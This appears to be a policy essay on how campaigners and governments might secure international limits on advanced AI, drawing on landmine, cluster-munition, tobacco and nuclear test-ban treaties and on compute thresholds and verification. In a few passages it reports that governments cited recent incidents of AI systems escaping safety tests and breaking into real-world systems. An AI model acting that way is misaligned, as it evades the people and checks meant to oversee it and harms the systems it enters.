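The Council of Europe, a regional body, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the United States signed it. NGOs took part in the negotiations as observers, but in early 2023 states moved the drafting into a group that excluded them, reportedly at the request of the United States. Campaigners against cluster munitions had a similar experience in Dublin when states negotiated Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty.

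### What campaigners ask for

Most nonprofits that want international limits on advanced AI have gathered signatures first and looked for governments later. The table shows the main campaigns.

| Campaign | What its supporters ask for | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do | More than 200 prominent signatories and an announcement at a UN high-level meeting, but no agreement |
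| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Signatures from leading AI scientists and public figures, but no ban |
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful systems | Support from more than 100 British parliamentarians by December 2025 |
| Team Human, with the Center for AI Safety | A global slowdown through international agreements | Promotion by online creators with over 300 million subscribers |
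| Joint call by more than 60 civil society organisations and experts | A global moratorium on frontier AI | Publicity, but no moratorium |

The campaign for red lines has had the most visible access to the UN. CeSIA helped to organise it, and Ressa announced it at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) press release. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Semafor doubted at the time that the United States and China would act on the call. The call's deadline is now less than a month away, and governments have not begun to negotiate.

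Part of the idea has spread, though. A year after the campaign's launch, the 21 governments proposed a body that would convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds, which is close to a red line. That would meet the first part of Betsill and Corell's test, since governments adopted a position close to what campaigners had told them. The second part is harder to meet because the governments cited another cause, saying that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and broken into real-world systems. Those incidents may well have mattered more than the campaign, and nobody has yet traced the proposal's wording to an NGO.

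The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically all intellectual tasks. None of these governments has offered that much, and neither the September call nor the Paris Call would ban it. The institute is better connected at the UN than most AI groups. It served with France and Finland as a co-champion for AI in an earlier UN programme on digital cooperation.

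Other groups mainly lobby legislators. ControlAI, a London-based nonprofit, briefs members of parliament individually and asks them to back its campaign publicly. According to *#TeamHuman*, Team Human collects American signatories' postal codes so that it can send each signature to the right member of Congress. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. These groups rarely appear in accounts of UN meetings, but ministers and parliaments decide what diplomats may agree to, as the campaign over Britain's cluster munitions showed.

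*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how broad the support can be. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the protest group Pause AI. Most are American, so their members vote in the country that has most firmly rejected international controls, but few would have any reason to send someone to UN meetings in Geneva.

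### Groups with other priorities

Many nonprofits at the UN care more about how companies and governments already use AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want a more inclusive global dialogue and urgent action on military use, the rule of law and human rights, and the environmental impact of data centres. One member, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the call for red lines, so the two agendas are compatible.

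Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, value the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when countries are cooperating less (*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). For governments that have just joined the discussion, the most pressing problem is often that they have too little AI, or AI that works badly in their languages. According to a brief that the Scientific Panel released the day before the Bridgetown summit, models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A campaign for a global slowdown may sound to these governments like a plan to keep them behind. Independent testing is easier to agree on, because it would help a country find out whether a model is dangerous and whether it works there.

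### Does ECOSOC status matter here?

Large human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have had consultative status for decades. It is unclear how many newer AI groups hold it. Some, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, became eligible to apply only recently because they were founded in 2023.

Consultative status has mattered little so far. The Dialogue accepts outside organisations with or without it, and the summits and the Security Council work by invitation. Status would matter more if the General Assembly convened a treaty conference under the UN's default rules, which favour accredited organisations. If a group applied for status by 1 June 2027, the Committee on NGOs would consider its application in 2028, after the deadline Guterres proposed.

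### The companies' own access

The companies that build advanced AI have had more access to the UN than most of the nonprofits that want to restrain them. France convened the Security Council's September meeting, where the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed members, as did Bengio. The Council may invite anyone it thinks competent to inform it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told members that the most important decisions could not be "made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

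The company leaders' requests overlap with what campaigners want. Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what a model can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio also asked for a shared reporting mechanism. If governments agree on one, nonprofits and companies could both claim credit, and the meeting records won't show who deserves it.

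Governments treat AI companies differently from cigarette makers. Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry, whereas in Paris AI companies signed the declaration alongside heads of government. Nonprofits such as LawZero could only support it. The companies know more about their systems than any regulator does, which gives officials a good reason to listen to them. That knowledge also lets the companies influence the standards they will later have to meet.

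Employees of AI companies sometimes ask for more than their leaders do in public. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 staff and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpace human oversight. Officials may find these insiders harder to dismiss than outside campaigners, because they build the systems and would be slowing their own work.

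## Would the same tactics work for advanced AI?

The landmine ban was useful even without the United States and Russia because its members had mines to get rid of. Almost no country is in that position with advanced AI, because a few companies in the United States and China make the most capable systems and other countries are far behind. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and a reported $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies will probably spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

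Advocates of international limits disagree about how to deal with this. Some want willing states to adopt a ban and hope that others will join. Others would start with a US-China agreement, a scientific panel whose findings would help prepare a framework treaty, or national laws.

### A ban by willing states

Supporters of a ban by willing states want some government to lead on AI as Canada did on landmines. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa about the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review that Bengio oversees. Attendees from government-linked policy bodies wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to shape the rules. Privately, some feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

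Changing forums would be relatively easy. The 21 governments behind September's Call for Control could meet wherever they liked, or ask the General Assembly to open talks by majority vote. But their treaty would mostly oblige members not to build systems they were not building anyway, much as the nuclear weapons ban does.

Some of the willing states control things the producers need, an advantage the landmine core group lacked. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government published the Call for Control. Members could also refuse to buy models that outside experts had not tested. Some advocates want middle powers to restrict trade with any country that keeps working towards superintelligence.

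But middle powers depend on the producers too. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse. A government that withheld chip-making machines would have to expect retaliation from a country that supplies its software and perhaps its defence.

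There is also a risk of writing rules that those affected will ignore. In February 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations then warned that UN talks might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports. His warning about weapons, which dozens of countries can make, applies with more force to frontier models, which fewer countries can make.

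Stigma is unlikely to restrain the United States and China if they stay outside a treaty. Bower's argument that a ban restrains states that haven't joined it held up best where the weapon was of modest use to them, and both governments expect advanced AI to be enormously useful. Still, a treaty among middle powers could establish a definition and a testing method that the United States and China might later adopt, and its members would give up little by joining.

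### What could play the part of field data?

Surgeons and deminers could show what landmines had already done, but the worst outcomes that people fear from advanced AI have not happened, so campaigners rely heavily on experts' forecasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and his co-authors work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Forecasts like these have the same weakness as the early estimates of mines in Afghanistan, and they are harder to correct because nobody can check them by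 counting.

Incident reports are closer to field data. The recent escapes of AI systems from safety tests, which the governments behind the Call for Control cited, seem to have moved governments faster than any campaign report on AI. But the public knows about such incidents mainly because companies disclose them, whereas deminers could find the duds that Israeli shells left in Lebanese fields without asking Israel.

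Evaluations, in which testers set a model tasks to find out what it can do, are more like the army's test firings. They are repeatable, and a regulator can run them before anyone gets hurt. But the M85 study found that the bomblet failed roughly ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests. A model may likewise do better or worse in use than in tests, and evaluators cannot yet say reliably by how much.

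The other problem is access to evidence inside AI companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if speed is the danger. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it was.

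A treaty could partly solve this by giving inspectors a legal right to the unredacted evidence. Without that right, an evaluator depends on the goodwill of the company it is evaluating, and a company that expected a damaging result could decline.

The burden of proof matters even more for advanced AI than it did for cluster munitions, because the evidence is so uncertain. Nobody can currently prove that a much more capable model would be safe or that it would be catastrophic. A rule that bans only systems shown to be dangerous would therefore ban very little, while one that bans every system not shown to be safe, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement asks for, would stop the leading companies' main work. The choice between these rules would decide most cases, so companies and campaigners will both fight hard over it.

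### Writing a definition for training runs

Much of the Oslo Process was a dispute over what counted as a cluster munition. An AI treaty would need a definition that covers dangerous systems without also covering useful ones. Most proposals start from the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

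The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* adds a separate ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI chose these limits to prevent superintelligence without restricting most household use.

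These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the draft would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

Drafters who copied the cluster munitions method would prohibit every training run above 10²² FLOP and leave the list of exceptions blank, so that anyone who wanted one had to argue for it. Some exceptions would be easy to agree on, such as models trained only on weather records or protein structures, much as delegates in Vienna quickly agreed to leave out flares and smoke. Exceptions for general-purpose models would be harder to write. Companies would ask for wording that fitted their own products, as governments did for their own weapons in Dublin.

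The drafters could then set conditions that a run must meet all at once, such as staying below a ceiling on computation, taking place in a monitored data centre, passing an outside evaluation and keeping the finished model secure against theft. A developer could not then make up for a huge run with a good test score, just as Article 2 stopped manufacturers from making an old bomblet legal by fitting a better fuze.

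The method suits AI in one respect, since an inspector can estimate the amount of computation from outside, using the chips and the electricity. The conditions in Article 2 that are easiest to check are also physical, such as weight and number. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the failure-rate limit that campaigners defeated, because it would depend on test results that the developer largely controls.

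But unlike a limit of 4 kg, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will become less strict over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same computation. A model trained at the limit in five years could be far more capable than one trained at it today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, so their draft also restricts some research on AI algorithms. That demands much more than any of the earlier treaties did. Governments have banned weapons many times, but telling computer scientists what they may study would alarm universities and courts that have no stake in any AI company.

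The definition of a cluster munition also had to account for very few civilian uses. General-purpose models write software and help doctors as well as hackers, so almost every government and industry would want an exception.

### How close should the companies get?

The tobacco treaty's Article 5.3 and its guidelines keep cigarette companies away from health policy, and campaigners could ask for a similar rule for AI companies, which stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on where a threshold falls. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects businesses with a stake in AI to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. They could also lobby through groups that look independent, as the tobacco industry did.

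The argument for including AI companies in negotiations is that regulators need their help, whereas health ministries never needed help from cigarette makers. To verify a training run, regulators would have to enter data centres and read the company's records with engineers who understand them. The conflict of interest is also less complete than with tobacco. The tobacco guidelines call the industry's interests irreconcilable with public health, but most governments want AI companies to succeed in at least some of their work.

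Some developers may even want a limit. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies that worry about catastrophe as caught in a collective action problem, because each expects its rivals to continue if it stops. They note that Elon Musk has said he joined the race partly because it would happen without him. A company in that position could welcome a rule that binds everyone, which cigarette makers never did. But a large company might also welcome a rule that burdens its smaller competitors more, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

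A reasonable compromise would let companies give evidence but not make decisions. A treaty could require them to open their records and host inspectors, while keeping their staff off national delegations and out of the body that sets the thresholds. Officials could still meet the companies, openly and when the rules require it, as the tobacco guidelines already allow. Copying the tobacco rules in full, including their treatment of groups that take industry money, would probably go too far. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies, and some of the nonprofits that campaigners would want at the negotiations have companies as members.

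### Shaming, mobilising and monitoring

Daily awards for good and bad delegations worked on undecided governments. The White House has already publicly rejected global controls, so giving it a Dirty Ashtray, the award for bad delegations, would reveal nothing new. Shame may work better on AI companies, which compete for a small pool of scientists who care what their colleagues think. But the effect can fade quickly, as it did when Google dropped its commitment on weapons.

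Public mobilisation could matter more for AI than it did for landmines, because the government with the most power over the technology is elected. Finke finds signs of public support for limits in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most countries. A known deadline for a decision seemed to matter in Britain in 2008, and an American campaign would have one if Congress had to decide by a set date. In China, independent campaigners have far less room to organise, so opponents will say that a successful American campaign would slow only one of the two competitors.

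Nonprofits could do some monitoring without permission. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and Finke takes his figures on how fast companies build them from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them. But outsiders can see a building and estimate its electricity use and still not know what the chips inside are doing. Landmine Monitor's researchers had a similar problem with military depots, but it mattered less because people eventually discover mines that have been laid.

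### Treaties take years

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates how quickly AI is improving on largely software tasks. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours.

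The table compares this with how long earlier treaties took, in months from the decision that launched each treaty to its first signatures.

| Treaty | Launched by | Months to signature | Further months to entry into force | Doublings before signature, at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | General Assembly vote, December 2016 | 9 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Landmines | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | 14 | 15 | 3.9 |
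| Cluster munitions | Oslo declaration, February 2007 | 21 | 20 | 5.8 |
| Tobacco | World Health Assembly request, May 1996 | 85 | 20 | 23.6 |

If the trend held, time horizons would grow about fifteenfold during a negotiation as fast as the one on landmines, from 27 hours to about 400, or ten working weeks. At the pace of the cluster munitions talks, they would reach roughly 1,500 hours, about nine months of full-time work. For the tobacco treaty, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions of hours, but that period is too long for extrapolation to be reliable. Even counting from the first negotiating session in October 2000, the tobacco treaty took 32 months, long enough for almost nine doublings.

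The doubling time looks solid as a measure of test performance. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate an error of that size amounts to only just over four months of progress.

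It is more doubtful whether test performance carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for work done there and 41 times longer than Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would equal only about 18 months of growth at METR's rate, roughly the length of one fast treaty negotiation. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, negotiators have much more time than the table suggests.

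A longer time horizon also does not by itself make a model more dangerous. The comparison is most useful as a warning about drafting, because any capability or threshold that negotiators write into the text at the start is likely to be out of date by the time the treaty is signed. The treaty therefore needs a quick way to update them without every parliament having to ratify it again.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer sets a legal precedent by letting a two-thirds majority of its members tighten existing controls for all of them. It resembles the AI problem in other ways too, since a small number of companies in rich countries made most of the chemicals, and members agreed to restrict trade in them with non-members. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, cites the protocol alongside the treaties on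 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The speaker claims only that governments have done comparable things before, not that the precedents make a halt to AI normal. The ozone negotiators had an easier task than AI negotiators would, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals and nobody has a substitute for more capable AI.

### Washington and Beijing first

Many advocates think the two leading countries have to act first because the industry is so concentrated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three dangers of a race: the United States could lose it, it could provoke a conflict that turns nuclear, or the AI could escape human control. The paper also disputes that a race is inevitable, since so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea.

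A pause by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke put the American lead at about seven months in July 2026, and by December the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best public models. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which would act unanimously. The two countries would also use their influence to bring in others. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between those two alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would fail within a couple of years.

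So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk. After President Xi's visit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place and nobody had said publicly who would receive the incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen two days later but, by Rachman's account, agreed on nothing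 significant.

This is still more than the two countries had a year earlier. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) treat regular talks as valuable in themselves. All three work for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that has long promoted crisis hotlines between nuclear powers.

Any limit would have to work between governments that do not trust each other, so nonprofits and academics have worked hard on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem into locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training run, and confirming that evaluation results are genuine. Locating chips is the easiest of the three, because few companies can make them and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

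For the other two, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six overlapping layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several. Some are on the chips and certify what they have computed. Others are outside the chips, such as taps on the network cables or sensors that estimate how much computation a building is doing. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The last group relies on people, including protected whistleblowers. Much of this needs development, and the paper devotes a chapter to open problems. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in the data centres, as nuclear inspectors visit reactors.

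Campaigners also have to explain how a limit would end, because few governments will permanently give up a technology this valuable. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, ozone and climate, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period he bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Five members left the Mine Ban Treaty in an orderly way under its six-month notice period, but six months is about as long as the American lead in AI.

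This route is open to several criticisms. Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also accept that the political will does not exist. Smaller countries would have to live under rules made by two governments, while Barbados and others have been asking for the opposite. Even Guerreschi, a sympathiser who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named the group after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

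### How scientists helped to get a test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on a smaller measure, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes it as the first agreement to regulate their nuclear competition. It is the best precedent for a campaign that needs the great powers to join a treaty from the start.

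Campaigners against nuclear tests could point to real harm. Fallout from an American test in 1954 caused the worst radiological disaster in US history, and tests were spreading radioactive material around the world. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's milk teeth and measured rising levels in them of strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout. According to a history of arms control quoted by the Nuclear Museum, the treaty was a direct response to public and scientific concern about environmental damage.

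Meanwhile, scientists from both sides were meeting in private at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first one in 1957. Rotblat (2001), one of the founders, recalled that relations between Soviet and Western scientists had hardly existed under Stalin, and that preparations began soon after his death. The conferences had no mandate and could not adopt anything. They were valuable because some attendees advised their governments and could take home arguments they had heard from the other side.

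*History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited Pugwash for the 1963 treaty and for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Karnofsky was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the research. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Pugwash's work cost very little. Its American branch asked for $50,000 in 1963 and ran on about half that in most years.

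This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Karnofsky stresses that he relied on a literature review and had not seen a detailed case for Pugwash's impact. That review, *Pugwash literature review* by the historian Rubinson (2019), says that the meetings are hard to study because they are private. Negotiators' praise also doesn't show that the leaders would have decided differently without the scientists. On Betsill and Corell's test, the scientists' message is well documented, but the change in governments' behaviour has several other good explanations.

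The influence of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear tests, is easier to trace. In November 1962, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, he asked President Kennedy whether he should see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Kennedy agreed. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders for months, eased Khrushchev's suspicions and helped to write the speech in which Kennedy proposed a new approach to the Soviet Union. Talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, and the treaty was ready for signature on 5 August. PeaceVoice promotes peace activism, so it has a reason to give Cousins a large role, but its account is specific enough to be convincing.

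Official talks began in 1955, eight years before the treaty was signed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The last stage took only weeks because both leaders had been through the Cuban missile crisis the previous October and already knew the technical issues. The treaty covered only tests that each side could check for itself. The two governments never agreed on inspections for underground explosions, so they left those out, and underground testing continued for decades. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

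Several parts of this could transfer to AI. Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements, which is close to the Pugwash model. A first agreement could cover only what both sides can observe, such as very large data centres, and leave the harder questions for later. But in 1963 the governments owned the weapons and could stop testing by giving an order. With AI, they would have to impose a limit on private companies, and AI has so far produced no equivalent of the fallout found in children's teeth.

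### A scientific panel, then a framework treaty

Another strategy is to start with facts that governments agree on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges researchers to develop verification tools and build a consensus on policy, and cites Pugwash and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. The test ban is another precedent. According to UNIDIR's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a Conference of Experts preceded the conference where governments tried to negotiate an end to testing. The experts met in 1958 to work out how countries could detect each other's explosions, a narrower question than whether to stop testing.

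The UN's Scientific Panel could do something similar for AI. It could identify which thresholds are measurable and which evaluations are reliable, though it is not allowed to prescribe policy. A framework treaty could then set general duties, as the FCTC did, and leave numerical limits to protocols. This strategy has the broadest appeal of the four because no country has to accept a limit at the outset and developing countries could get help with testing.

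Its weakness is that it can take a long time. The climate panel began work in 1988 and governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, but they did not agree on binding targets until 1997, and global emissions have kept rising. If AI followed the same timetable, the first binding targets would come in the mid-2030s. Governments moved much faster on ozone, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. How long it takes depends on whether the main producers come to want a rule.

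Some writers think that even a framework is too ambitious for now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a group who expect ratification to be infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate existing institutions. Koh and Walton (2026) see an opportunity, and say in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the technology companies' own warnings call for urgent work on international law.

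### Domestic law first

National laws came before each of the successful treaties. Senator Leahy's ban on landmine exports came five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and Brazil and Thailand had restricted tobacco before they argued for the FCTC. Governments that already had such laws knew they were workable and wanted other countries to follow. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), most binding AI regulation so far has also come from states rather than treaties, above all from the EU's AI Act.

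National law also appeals for AI because a few legislatures could regulate nearly all the producers. ControlAI and Team Human already lobby legislators, and an American statute on testing or reporting would cover most of the leading companies. No treaty could make the United States accept such a rule before Congress or the president wanted one. The EU's law shows that a large market also has some power over foreign companies. Since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

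National laws can also be slow. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it three years later, after rushing in provisions for generative AI, which few people had been thinking about when drafting began. The argument about competition is strongest against national laws. American companies will tell Congress that a limit binding only them would let China overtake them, and by most estimates their lead is now only months.

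The argument applies much less to rules that would barely slow development, such as requirements to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give outside evaluators full access. Those rules would also produce the records that an inspector or a scientific panel would need, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic was free to redact from METR's report.
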